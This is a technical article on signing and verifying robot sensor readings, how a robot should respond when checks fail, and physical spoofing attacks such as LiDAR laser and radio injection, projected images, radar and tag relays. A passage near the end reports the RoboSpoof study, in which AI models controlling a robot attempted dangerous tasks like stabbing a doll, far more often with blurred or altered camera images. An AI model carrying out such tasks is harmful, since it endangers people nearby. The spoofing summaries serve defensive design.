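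The replacements also carry some uncertainty. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic had published a separate result that week which weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys. The result breaks neither in practice, but Anthropic is somewhat less confident in them for the long term. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a serious attack on HAWK, another post-quantum signature method, and an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer encryption rounds than the standard. Neither attack affected systems in use, so AES-CMAC and AES-GMAC remain reasonable choices.

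Because so much is changing, the ability to replace the algorithm matters more than choosing the perfect one. Otto explains that the NSA's advisory stresses replaceability as much as strength, because equipment bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years. The advisory tells operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and identify equipment that they can't update. The same inventory makes sense for a robot and should include the signatures on firmware as well as those on readings.

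The hardest part to replace is the code in a sensor's permanent memory that checks the bootloader. If that code accepts only one signature method and someone breaks that method, no update can repair the sensor. A buyer can ask for a sensor whose permanent code already supports a post-quantum method, with enough spare memory and computing power to handle larger keys. Once the whole fleet has switched, the operator should make the verifiers refuse the old method, because otherwise they will still accept signatures forged with it.

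## Deciding what the robot does when verification fails

A failed check shows that something is wrong with a reading, but not whether a person is there. The safety controller has to respond within milliseconds, so the designer must choose the response in advance.

### The decision table

The verifier returns one of four results for each reading. If the tag matches, the result is valid when the reading is recent and late when it is older than the designer allows. The result is invalid if the tag doesn't match, and missing if the reading has no tag or the verifier doesn't finish in time. The reading itself shows either a person nearby or a clear path.

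| Check | Reading shows a person | Reading shows a clear path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | Slow or stop, depending on the distance | Keep working |
| Invalid | Start braking at once and raise a security alarm | Discard the reading, rely on the last valid one until it is too old, then stop; raise a security alarm |
| Late | Start braking at once and log the delay | Subtract the distance that person and robot may have covered since, and stop if too little remains |
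| Missing | Start braking at once and log the gap | Discard the reading, rely on the last valid one until it is too old, then stop; log the gap |

A valid report of a person may still come from a mannequin, but the robot has no reason to treat it differently from any other valid report. When a report fails verification, an attacker may have invented the person, interference may have damaged a true report, or an attacker may have corrupted a true report's tag so that the robot ignores it. In the last two cases someone is there, and even a small chance of that justifies a stop.

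A late report of a person is genuine but out of date. In 0.3 s, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m and may have left or come closer, so the robot has to assume the worker is closer. A report may lack a tag because it came from an old camera that can't sign or because the verifier has crashed, and neither cause makes the person less likely to be real.

Braking at once after an isolated verification failure barely slows the robot, because the next valid scan arrives 50 ms later and shows a clear path.

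The robot can carry on as normal only when a valid reading shows a clear path. It can still use a late reading if it allows for how much the gap may have shrunk during the delay. Suppose a scan shows nobody within 5 m but arrives 0.3 s later than the reaction time allows for. The person and the robot in the running example approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so they may be 0.78 m closer. That leaves at least 4.22 m free, well above the separation distance of 1.77 m. If the scan had shown only 2 m of free space, 1.22 m would remain and the robot would have to stop.

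The same calculation gives the time the robot can keep moving without a valid reading. If the last valid reading showed nobody within 4 m, the robot can continue for (4 − 1.77) / 2.6 = 0.86 s before it has to brake, which is 17 scans at 20 scans a second. This works only if the sensor has an open view of those 4 m, because someone hidden by a cabinet or a doorway could step out much closer.

Wang, Nielson and Nielson (2014) developed a formal method for this kind of planning in *A Framework for Hybrid Systems with Denial-of-Service Security Attack*. A designer specifies what a machine does when expected control messages fail to arrive, then proves that it stays safe whatever its surroundings do. They applied the method to an example from train control.

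Readings that can't be verified can trigger a stop, but they never count as evidence that the path is clear. Ding and colleagues treat the onboard LiDAR on their humanoid similarly. It can stop the robot near an obstacle, but their safety argument doesn't rely on it, relying instead on an external light curtain and the layout of the cell.

### Hiding a person or halting the robot

Suppose an attacker has attached a device to the cable between the scanner and the robot. The device can change, delay or drop frames, but the attacker doesn't have the key, so they can't create a valid tag. A worker is standing 1.5 m from the robot.

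1. The designer wants to stop false reports from halting the robot, so the robot ignores any report of a person that fails the check.
2. The attacker flips one bit in the tag of every frame that shows the worker. The robot discards these frames and keeps moving towards the worker.
3. The designer reverses the rule, so that every failed check stops the robot. The worker is now safe.
4. The attacker keeps flipping bits after the worker has left. The robot stands still for as long as the attacker likes.

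The robot can tell from a wrong tag that a frame has changed, but not what the frame originally showed. If it stopped for failed frames that show a person and ignored failed frames that show a clear path, an attacker could make it ignore a person 1.5 m away by changing the distance in the frame to 5 m.

No other rule based on this link alone can solve the problem, because the attacker can send the same spoiled frames whether or not a worker is present. The robot receives identical data in both cases, so it has to respond the same way. Moving endangers any worker who is there, while stopping loses work if nobody is. Choosing at random only mixes the two harms. A stronger signature doesn't help, since the attacker could get the same result by cutting the cable. The robot needs information that reaches it some other way, such as from a second sensor on its own cable.

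Until it has that, the robot should stop. If a worker is within reach for 1% of the working time and failures are unrelated to the worker's presence, there is a 1% chance that someone is within reach when a check fails. This is about 1,000 times the threshold of roughly 1 in 100,000 calculated earlier for a needless stop costing €50.

Signing reveals that a reading was altered but does not by itself give the robot a usable reading in its place. It can even make the robot slightly easier to halt, because one wrong bit invalidates a whole tagged camera picture, even though that bit would usually make no difference to the person detector. This hardly helps an attacker who could have unplugged the camera, but it makes chance errors more disruptive.

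Anderson and Shumailov reach a similar conclusion about inputs designed to fool machine learning in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*. Such inputs are much easier to detect than to resist, so they recommend that a robot switch to a more cautious mode when it detects one. They also describe "stress jamming", in which an opponent could flood an area with these inputs to keep robots in that mode. They leave this problem to future research.

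### What signing still achieves

If a robot that retreats from people only slows or stops for an unverified report, and never chooses a direction based on it, an attacker on the link can't steer the robot by faking a person. The separation distance protects people just as well under this rule, because it is calculated for a robot that stops rather than swerves.

The attacker also can't remove a worker from a frame unnoticed, because the altered frame fails verification and the robot halts instead of moving into the worker.

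A failed check can also raise a security alarm separate from the person alarm. Staff who see "person in zone" look for a person, and a technician who sees "front scanner: authentication failed" checks the cable. If the technician finds nobody in the zone, staff have no reason to distrust the next person alarm.

CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for the security of industrial components, has two requirements that are relevant to this alarm. At all but the lowest security level, a component must report each security issue it detects, not just log it. Its error messages must also not help an attacker. The robot's display should therefore name the affected sensor but leave details, such as whether the tag or the counter was wrong, to a protected log.

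The log should contain the rejected frame and its tag, the counter, the time, the CRC result, and the robot's speed and position. At 20 LiDAR scans a second and 300 kB per scan, storing every scan would take 6 MB a second, or about 346 GB in a 16-hour day. The robot can instead keep recent scans in temporary memory and save only the 10 seconds before and after a failure, which takes 120 MB. It also needs a limit on how many recordings it keeps, so that an attacker can't fill the disk and erase the first recording.

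These records can show that the data changed after the sensor signed it, but not who changed it. A pattern in the failures may suggest where to look first, such as a maintenance laptop that was connected during every failure.

### Which actions should wait for proof

A robot may do things other than stop when it detects a person, and the harm from acting on a false report varies greatly. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) uses the example of electromagnetic locks in a power failure to show that how a door should fail depends on its purpose. For the building to be both safe and secure, office doors should unlock so that employees can escape, but the doors of safes should stay locked.

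| Action | Harm if the report is false | Harm if the robot waits and the report is true | Proof needed first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow or stop | Usually lost time | Serious injury | No |
| Release a dangerous grip | A dropped part | Serious injury | No |
| Retreat or swerve | The attacker chooses the robot's path | Little, if the robot stops instead | Yes |
| Call the emergency services | A wasted journey, and distrust of later calls | Delayed treatment | For an automatic call |
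| Unlock a door | A burglar gets in | Someone waits outside, or a rescuer loses time | Yes, with a manual way out |
| Override an operator | The operator loses control at a bad moment | Depends on what the operator can see | Usually |

For robots that take their plans from a language model, *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) similarly requires valid authorization for ordinary tasks but lets a small set of emergency actions be approved in advance. These include stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. Returning to a marked position gives an attacker less influence than a free retreat because the attacker can't choose the destination, though the robot still needs a clear path there.

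Calling for help is the hardest case because a delay may be fatal. One option is for the robot to call an ambulance itself only if the report passes verification. If verification fails, the robot immediately sends the report to a colleague on duty, with the picture and a note that the check failed. The colleague can then look at the scene and decide whether to call an ambulance.

The rule for doors applies only to the robot's command. Under CENELEC's draft, authentication must not prevent local emergency actions, so a person inside must always be able to push the door open by hand.

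Overriding an operator can be dangerous even when the robot only stops. Suppose an arm has trapped a worker against a bench, and a colleague is using the hand controls to back it away. If the robot stopped because of an unverified report of a person behind the arm, the worker would stay trapped. The robot should warn the colleague but let them continue at low speed, because they can see whether anyone is there.

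### Keeping essential functions working

IEC 62443 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-3 (IEC, 2013) states that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures. It adds that security measures from office computing often have this potential. A security action may temporarily interrupt a non-essential function, so a risk assessment has to identify which functions are essential.

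Siemens describes essential functions as those that maintain health, safety and the environment of the equipment, and says they can include safety functions. For a robot near people, detecting a person and stopping is an essential function. The emergency stop button must therefore work without a login or a valid certificate, and a crashed verifier must not block a stop.

A security check can also impair a safety function by using up computing power. By Richmond's measurements, a laptop takes about 0.125 ms to verify an Ed25519 signature, so 8,000 forged messages a second would keep it fully occupied. At 100 bytes per message, that is only 6.4 megabits a second. A person detector on the same processor would slow down or stop. CENELEC's draft requires limits on the resources that security functions use, and running the verifier on a separate processor would enforce such a limit.

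At its two highest security levels, the draft requires a device that protects a network boundary, such as a firewall, to block all communication if its protection fails. This suits a robot that stops when it no longer receives a "clear" signal. But if the robot keeps moving until it receives a "stop" message, the failed firewall would block that message and disable the safety function.

The principle doesn't settle whether a robot should stop on every failed check. Under the draft, a component should maintain essential functions in a degraded mode during an attack on availability. Continued production is probably not an essential function for an arm that tightens screws, but delivering urgent medication may be one for a hospital robot. The hospital therefore needs another way to deliver the medication, or a robot that can continue with less capability. According to *Converging Safety and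 Security* (2026), another draft standard, prEN 50742, defines measures against the corruption of safety-related data and control functions.

### Safe states other than standstill

If an attack prevents normal operation, CENELEC's draft requires each output of a component to go to a predetermined state. The output can lose power, hold its last known good value or take a fixed value. One robot may need all three. A fixed arm's motors can lose power if its brakes hold it, its gripper should keep its last force so it doesn't drop the part, and its speed limit can fall to a fixed low value. Holding the last measured distance to a worker would be dangerous, because the robot would treat a worker walking towards it as though they had stopped.

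*Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) describes a controller that carries out a fail-safe command whenever a remote command breaks the agreed protocol. The design assumes that doing nothing is safe, but some machines, according to the paper, have no command that is safe in every situation. The fail-safe may also depend on the integrity of the device that triggers it. As a backup, the controller could alert an operator to bring the machine to a safe state by hand.

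A humanoid has to keep its balance, so doing nothing is unsafe. A verifier that shut down every device with an invalid tag could disable a balance sensor and make the robot fall.

Mobile robots may also have to avoid stopping in certain places. Anderson and Shumailov report that some countries require autonomous vehicles to have a "safety kernel", which slows the vehicle and stops it without changing lane if the driving software becomes confused. They add that this is harder than it looks, because vehicles often can't tell which lane they are in at road works. A delivery robot that loses its sensor in a fire door could keep moving at 1.0 m/s for the 0.86 s after its last valid reading, covering another 0.86 m before braking. That may clear the doorway, but it wouldn't get the robot across a road.

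When verification fails, an arm that can limit the force of any contact can switch to slow, force-limited work instead of stopping. This is safe without detecting people from afar, and an attacker with access to the scanner's cable can then slow the arm but not stop it. Force-limited work is unsuitable if the arm holds a knife or a hot part, and the designer has to show that the force limit doesn't depend on the compromised link.

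### How often genuine readings fail

A verifier can err by accepting a counterfeit message or by discarding a genuine one. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) measures these errors separately. The security level is one minus the probability of the first, and the reliability level depends on the probability of the second. With a 16-byte tag, the chance of accepting a random guess is negligible, so wrongly rejected readings are the practical problem.

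A correctly calculated MAC never rejects an intact message. Rejections of genuine readings come from transmission errors, lost synchronization and expired keys. Larger readings are more likely to contain transmission errors. A 300 kB LiDAR scan contains 2.4 million bits, so a link that corrupts one bit in a trillion spoils about 2.4 scans in a million.

Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects one frame in a million, and every rejection causes a full stop. A scanner that sends 20 frames a second for 16 hours produces:

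20 × 3,600 × 16 = 1,152,000 frames a day

The robot then makes about one needless stop a day. With six such sensors it makes about seven, and a fleet of 500 such robots makes almost 3,500, or one every 17 seconds. If a person has to deal with each stop, the fleet needs a large staff. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) that robots that defer to people too readily can overwhelm operators. They still list authenticated sensing as something future robots may include, so a builder will probably have to measure the rejection rate rather than look it up.

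A robot with an open view can bridge an isolated failure using its last valid reading. A robot that monitors only a fixed zone of 1.77 m can't, because the reading doesn't show whether someone is just outside the zone. Its designer can instead require two successive failures before it stops. If errors are independent, the probability for any pair of frames is one in a trillion:

1,152,000 × 0.000001² ≈ 0.00000115 stops a day

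This is about one stop in 2,400 years. In return, the robot may respond one frame (50 ms) later. At 2.6 m/s, this delay increases the separation distance by 130 mm, from 1.77 m to 1.90 m. The delay need apply only to failed frames that show a clear path, because the robot can brake at once when a failed frame shows a person, as in the decision table.

Real errors often come in groups, because a loose connector or a nearby motor can disturb several frames in a row. If one failure in ten leads directly to another, the robot makes 0.115 needless stops a day, or about one every nine days. This is still a large improvement, but it is far short of one stop every 2,400 years.

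Requiring two failed frames before the robot stops reduces accidental stops but not deliberate ones, because failures caused by an attacker are not independent and spoiling two frames is no harder than spoiling one. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) proposes a similar rule for a car's headlamps, which must avoid harm after a first failure and enter a safe state after a second. This improves both safety and availability, but the paper also notes that a failure of the car's internal network, although very rare by chance, is easy for an intruder with access to it to cause.

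An attacker could also spoil every second frame. Two failures would never occur in a row, so the robot would keep working with valid frames 100 ms apart. The extra 130 mm covers this gap, so the worker remains protected. The verifier should still count failures and raise an alarm after, say, three in a minute. At one error in a million frames, chance alone would produce that many about once in 10,000 years. A loose cable could also trigger the alarm, and it would need attention too.

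### Restarting and repeated triggering

A latched stop keeps the robot stopped after the cause has gone, until a person confirms the restart. Ding and colleagues latch every stop on their humanoid, following the principle of "no automatic restart" in two European standards, EN ISO 13850 and EN 60204-1. But a protective stop can allow work to resume automatically, and many robots that slow down and stop around passers-by would be impractical if someone had to confirm every restart.

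After a failed check, a designer can make the restart depend on what happened:

- After a valid report of a person, the robot resumes under its normal rule once valid readings show a clear path.
- After an isolated failure, it resumes when it has received valid, clear readings for one second, which is 20 frames.
- After repeated failures, it stays stopped until a technician has inspected the link, the verifier has repeated the attestation exchange and agreed new session keys, and an authorized person has confirmed the restart.

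Unlike the stop command, the restart command needs proof that it is genuine, because a forged restart could set the robot moving while the technician is beside it.

Automatic restarts force an attacker to spoil many more frames. If a person needs five minutes to restart the robot each time, an attacker can keep it halted for 16 hours by spoiling 192 frames. If the robot resumes after one second of valid readings, the attacker has to spoil one frame in every 20, or 57,600 in total, which leaves a much clearer pattern in the log. But repeated automatic restarts can surprise people who have come to see what is wrong, so the robot should allow only a few in an hour before it latches. After that, the attacker again needs only one frame for each manual restart, but a technician is already looking for the cause.

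The robot must not become less cautious as failures accumulate. If it treated a scanner as faulty after ten failures and carried on without it, an attacker could corrupt ten frames and hide a person from then on. After repeated failures, the robot should switch to a spare link, work slowly with limited force, or be taken out of service.

A security alarm should inform staff everywhere but stop only the robots that rely on the affected sensor. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* warns that an attacker can exploit alerts about an ongoing attack to deny service. If one robot's alarm stopped the whole fleet, an attacker could trigger that shutdown with a device on a single cable.

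Staff are also more likely to bypass the check if the robot stops all day, so the designer can provide an approved way to keep working. The robot could, for example, move slowly while a trained operator watches the area and holds down a switch that stops the robot when released. The operator would need a personal login to start this mode, and it would end automatically after perhaps 30 minutes. The switch should have its own cable to the safety controller, so that an attacker on the scanner's link can't keep the robot moving after the operator lets go.

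## Physical deception that a valid signature cannot reveal

In physical deception, an attacker uses light, radio, sound or a decoy to make an unmodified sensor measure something misleading. The attacker doesn't touch the sensor's key, firmware or cable, so attestation succeeds and every authentication tag matches.

### Four properties of a reading

If the front scanner reports an object at 1.5 m, anyone who acts on this reading relies on four properties. Cryptography supports only three of them: origin, integrity and freshness.

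| Property | What it means here | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | The front scanner produced the reading | A key that only the scanner and the verifier hold |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the 1.5 m since | A tag that covers the data |
| Freshness | The scanner measured it just now | A counter, a time and an occasional nonce |
| Truth | Something really is 1.5 m away | Nothing in the signature |

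Even signing a reading at the moment of measurement, as Shen and colleagues propose, doesn't prove that the reading is true, because the scene affects the tag only through the reading. If a worker and a mannequin at the same spot produce the same distances, they also produce the same tag for a given counter and time, so a verifier that accepts one must accept the other. A longer key doesn't change this, and neither does attestation, since the approved firmware is working as its manufacturer intended.

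Signing still makes attacks harder, because an attacker who could have forged a message from anywhere on the network now has to get a transmitter, projector or decoy within range of the sensor.

### Injected laser returns

A typical LiDAR sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

A LiDAR echo from 1.5 m away arrives after 10 nanoseconds, and an echo from a wall at 6 m arrives after 40 nanoseconds. The detector registers when light arrives and how strong it is, but not what sent it. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 10 nanoseconds and is stronger than the wall's echo, the LiDAR records a point at 1.5 m and signs it.

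An attacker who only sends recorded pulses back can't make a phantom appear closer to the sensor than the attacker is, because the light has to reach the attacker first. To place one closer, the attacker must know when and in which direction the sensor will fire next.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured how many points a laser could add to a LiDAR's output. They then tested the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, on prepared data containing such points rather than in a car on a road, and it reported a false obstacle in about 75% of attempts. In simulation, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from setting off.

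*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed earlier physical demonstrations of LiDAR spoofing and found that none had worked from more than 15 m away or on a target moving faster than 5 km/h. The team built equipment that tracked a vehicle's LiDAR automatically and tested it from up to 110 m away on a vehicle driving at 60 km/h.

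Their most quoted result is a success rate of at least 96% in hiding an object from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h until the vehicle is 20 m away, its braking distance at that speed. They also report injecting at least 1,000 points to create false objects at the same speed, more than enough for the outline of a person. For example, a LiDAR with rows 2° apart and a point every 0.2° along each row would record about 70 points (5 rows of 14) from a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide standing 10 m away.

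Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. Both false and hidden objects had serious consequences, including a crash into a mock-up of a parked car. They ran the hiding tests on this vehicle at only 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, so the 60 km/h result and the crash come from separate experiments.

A robot moving at 1 m/s is much easier to aim at than a car at 60 km/h. But all these tests used vehicle LiDARs, so they don't show how a factory's safety laser scanner would respond.

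### Electromagnetic interference

Wires and circuits inside a sensor can act as small antennas. A strong radio signal creates voltages in them, and the electronics may treat these as measurements. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, produced four effects in this way, without modifying the sensors:

- They shifted measured distances by up to 10 cm.
- They erased some or all of the points.
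- They made the LiDAR shut down.
- They added false points in a pattern of their choice.

The 10 cm error would matter little to the example robot, whose separation distance already includes 20 cm for reach and measurement error. Five object detectors kept more than 92% of their accuracy when the researchers simulated the error on recorded road scenes.

The sensor's own fault detection erased some of the points. The interference made a temperature sensor inside one LiDAR report values between −200 and 150 °C when the actual temperature was about 40 °C. The LiDAR then discarded its measurements as a precaution. A signature on the remaining points would be valid, because the approved firmware discards data during a fault.

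Attackers could hide a car from one LiDAR at distances of up to 5.5 m. On slowly moving vehicles, the attack worked in 87% of frames when the attackers followed the target and in 84% when they stood at the roadside. It still worked with the antenna pointed 35° to the side.

The forced shutdown worked only from 30 to 50 cm away. Standing that close would stop most robots anyway, but the shutdown continues after the attacker leaves, until somebody restarts the sensor.

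The evidence for false people is thinner. Jin and colleagues put the shape of a pedestrian into the point clouds of two LiDARs. With another signal, they added more than 16,000 points in a wall-like ring around the sensor, compared with about 3,000 in earlier laser attacks on the same LiDAR model. However, they measured only how many points they injected and how well they controlled the pattern, not how often a detector would report a person. They also did not test commercial self-driving vehicles. Equipment costing about $2,300 was enough for all four effects, so an assessor shouldn't rule out the attack because of its cost.

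Interference can also produce false touches. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) injected false readings into robots' tactile sensors and warn that an attacker could make a robot hand crush a fragile object or drop a dangerous one. If an arm switches to force-limited work when its scanner fails, and measures contact with such sensors, the same attacker may also be able to stop it in that mode or conceal a real collision.

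### Which LiDARs resist which attacks

Newer LiDARs have two features that make attacks harder. With timing randomisation, the sensor varies when it fires, so an attacker can't easily predict the timing. With pulse fingerprinting, it sends pulses in a pattern, probably a particular interval between two pulses, and rejects echoes without that pattern. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

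Fingerprinting works like a message authentication code for light, but it is much weaker. Sato and colleagues explain that a more complex pattern needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Because the sensor has only a few pulses to compare, an attacker who sends very many will sometimes match the interval by chance.

The table combines the results of Sato and colleagues and Jin and colleagues.

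| Attack | Older LiDAR | Random timing only | Random timing and pulse pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False object by laser | Works | Largely blocked | Largely blocked |
| Hidden object by laser | Works | Works | Works with a method from 2025 |
| False person shape by radio waves | Works on the VLP-16 | Works on the RS-16 | No result for the three models |
| Erased points by radio waves | All points | All points | Some points, on all three models |
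| Forced shutdown by radio waves | Works on the VLP-16 | Not observed on the RS-16 | Works on the RS-M1, not observed on the other two |

A buyer worried about a robot detecting people who aren't there should prefer a sensor with random timing, but shouldn't rely on it completely. Sato and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a laser attack to stay synchronised with such a sensor. But Jin and colleagues list the RS-16 as having random timing, and they still made it register the shape of a pedestrian. A result of "not observed" also doesn't establish that a sensor is resistant, because a stronger signal might have worked.

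Newer LiDAR models are not safe in general. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* describes an earlier study in which Sato and others examined nine commercial LiDARs and found weaknesses in both first-generation and later models.

### Projected and displayed images

A camera measures how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. A projected image of a person sends real light into the lens, so the camera records the scene correctly and signs the picture. The error arises later, when the detector classifies the projection as a person.

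In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) deceived two commercial driver-assistance systems by projecting images onto roads and by inserting road signs into a digital billboard's video for a fraction of a second. A Tesla Model X treated a projected pedestrian as real and slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour. The result applies to the software of that time, and the car only slowed down. But such an image would have more effect on a robot that has to stop even for weak evidence of a person.

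Ambient light limits the attack. A 3,000-lumen office projector throwing a picture 2 m high and 3.5 m wide adds about 430 lux to the surface. Factory halls often have 300 to 500 lux, so a projected figure would be clearly visible there. It would disappear in direct sunlight, which can reach 100,000 lux.

The figure's apparent distance depends on the camera. A system with a single camera may estimate distance from size, assuming that people are about 1.8 m tall. A figure 3.6 m tall on a wall 4 m away looks as tall to the camera as a real person 2 m away, so the system places it 2 m from the robot. A depth camera measures the distance to the wall and places the figure at 4 m, outside the example robot's separation distance of 1.77 m.

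Patterns can deceive some depth cameras as well. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes make such systems misjudge an obstacle's distance. A stereo camera finds the same detail in two pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses / shift

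In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.12 m apart, a board 4 m away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the board has stripes that repeat every 50 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 80 pixels. That would put the board at 1.5 m, even though both images and their signatures are genuine.

Some robots recognise objects with models trained on pictures and text. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), who studied household robots in simulation, describe how printed words in a scene can override what such a model would otherwise recognise. Some detectors might therefore mistake a box labelled "person" for a human, although the study concerned household objects rather than people.

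A blurred picture can be almost as harmful as a false one. RoboSpoof, a study from November 2026, gave five AI models control of a real two-armed robot with three cameras and told them to do dangerous things that they should have refused to do, such as stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll. According to a Russian news report, *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), the models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials with clear pictures, 263 of 300 with blurred pictures, and 291 of 300 when the researchers replaced the dangerous objects in the pictures with harmless ones.

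Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious model when the pictures were blurred. It attempted 45% of the tasks, while the other four models attempted 97% to 100%. The bottles in the tests were empty and the socket had no power. A separate AI model judged the attempts, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the percentages measure dangerous decisions rather than injuries.

RoboSpoof digitally blurred camera frames and replaced objects in them, but it didn't test false reports of people. If the cameras had signed their frames, a verifier could have detected both changes. A greasy lens or a false label on a real bottle could have a similar effect without invalidating any signature.

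### Mannequins, posters and other decoys

A safety laser scanner reports anything in its zone, so a cardboard box triggers it as well as a mannequin does. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

A camera-based detector is more selective, but a life-size photograph on a stand can still pass as a person in a system like Bricher and Müller's, because the depth camera measures a real distance to it. The photograph has to be inside the protected zone to stop the example robot. If it hung on a wall 5 m away, the camera would measure 5 m and the robot would keep running.

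A mannequin also has the right depth and casts a natural shadow. It usually stands still, but so does a worker reading a display, so it would be dangerous for a robot to ignore motionless figures.

Moving decoys could remove even this difference. *RoboFake* (2026) examines humanoid face robots that someone might build to pass for a human on camera. Because the camera films a real object, the lighting and shadows are consistent and the footage has no traces of digital editing. A face that moves, talks and reacts may also pass checks for signs of life. The robot faces now on sale do not look human. The paper is about software that detects faked videos, so it doesn't show how a robot's safety sensors would classify such a machine.

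The main weakness of decoys is that someone has to place them, and staff can find and remove them. Staff would soon work out how a mannequin got into a locked production hall, but a folding figure left in a hospital corridor at night could delay a delivery robot until someone walks past.

### False radar echoes and sounds

Many radars send out a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance. Suppose the frequency rises by 30 MHz every microsecond. An echo from an object 1.5 m away arrives 10 nanoseconds after the signal was sent, so its frequency is 0.3 MHz lower than the one the radar is now transmitting. If a signal from another transmitter arrives with the same 0.3 MHz difference, the radar measures an object at 1.5 m.

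In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2024) built a system that works out the settings of an unfamiliar vehicle radar while it is running. They could then add, remove or move objects in the radar's output. They demonstrated this with a working prototype, but did not test it on the safety radars sold for factories.

An attacker may not need a transmitter, because a small metal object of the right shape can reflect radio waves as strongly as a person. Radar also measures speed, so a stationary reflector doesn't resemble someone walking. But a robot that stops for any object in its zone will still stop for the reflector.

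Attackers can also deceive robots that react to speech through their microphones. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied physical sensor attacks on robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn sensor data directly into movements and can use sound as well as images. If a loudspeaker plays "Stop, there's someone behind you", the microphone records a real sound and can sign the recording. The robot has good reason to stop, because a colleague might shout the same words.

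### Relaying a worn tag

If a worker's radio tag signs each announcement of its presence with its own key, an attacker can't forge an announcement but can relay a genuine one. One device near the robot picks up the robot's nonce and forwards it to a second device beside a tag in the changing room. The tag signs the nonce, and the two devices relay the reply to the robot, which receives a fresh, correct signature from a tag that may be 60 m away.

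Brands and Chaum proposed a remedy called distance bounding in 1993. The robot sends an unpredictable challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Radio waves travel 0.30 m in a nanosecond and no relay can make them faster, so the tag can't be farther away than

maximum distance = speed of light × (measured time − tag's processing time) / 2

If the tag needs 100 nanoseconds to respond and the robot measures 110, the tag is at most 1.5 m away. A relay from 60 m away adds at least 400 nanoseconds, so the robot detects the deception.

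The attacker's device near the robot could reply early by guessing, so the protocol uses many quick rounds, each with a random one-bit challenge. The right answer depends on the challenge and on a secret that the robot and the tag agreed on beforehand. With an even chance in each round, an attacker guesses all the answers in 32 rounds correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Some simpler protocols give the attacker a three-in-four chance in each round, which raises the success rate to about one in 10,000 attempts. At ten attempts a second, the attacker would then produce a false presence roughly every 17 minutes.

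Small timing errors weaken the bound considerably. If the tag's processing time varies by 100 nanoseconds and the robot has to accept the slowest replies, an attacker may be able to use a tag 15 m farther away than the robot assumes. Distance bounding therefore needs radio hardware with a short, constant delay. An ordinary digital signature is much too slow for the timed part, but the tag can sign the exchange afterwards.

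Attackers can also manipulate the radio signal itself. In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2022) attacked distance measurements between commercial ultra-wideband chips, the kind found in phones and car keys. Without knowing the cryptographic key, they made a device 12 m away appear to be at 0 m in up to 4% of attempts. At a 4% success rate, someone trying to halt a robot that measures ten times a second could create a false presence about every 2.5 seconds.

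Distance bounding limits only how near a tag can falsely appear. An attacker who blocks a worker's direct signal and relays it with a delay of 40 nanoseconds makes the worker seem 6 m farther away. A robot that relies on tags alone therefore can't ignore a tag that appears distant, because its owner may be close. The robot also can't tell whether anyone is wearing the tag, so a tagged jacket left on a nearby chair will pass every test.

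### Real people who stand in the way

Suppose a person deliberately stands in front of the robot. The reading has the right origin, and it is unaltered, fresh, and true. The robot has to stop, since the person's motives don't make a collision less harmful.

One person can block a wide corridor. The example robot needs 1.08 m of separation even at 0.5 m/s, so if it is 0.6 m wide, it needs 1.68 m of free width to pass someone. A person 0.5 m wide in the middle of a corridor can therefore block the robot unless the corridor is at least 3.86 m wide, and a person who steps sideways can block a wider one.

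*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who repeatedly blocked a robot's path. The researchers programmed the robot to move towards adults when such behaviour was likely. This probably works better with children than with a determined saboteur.

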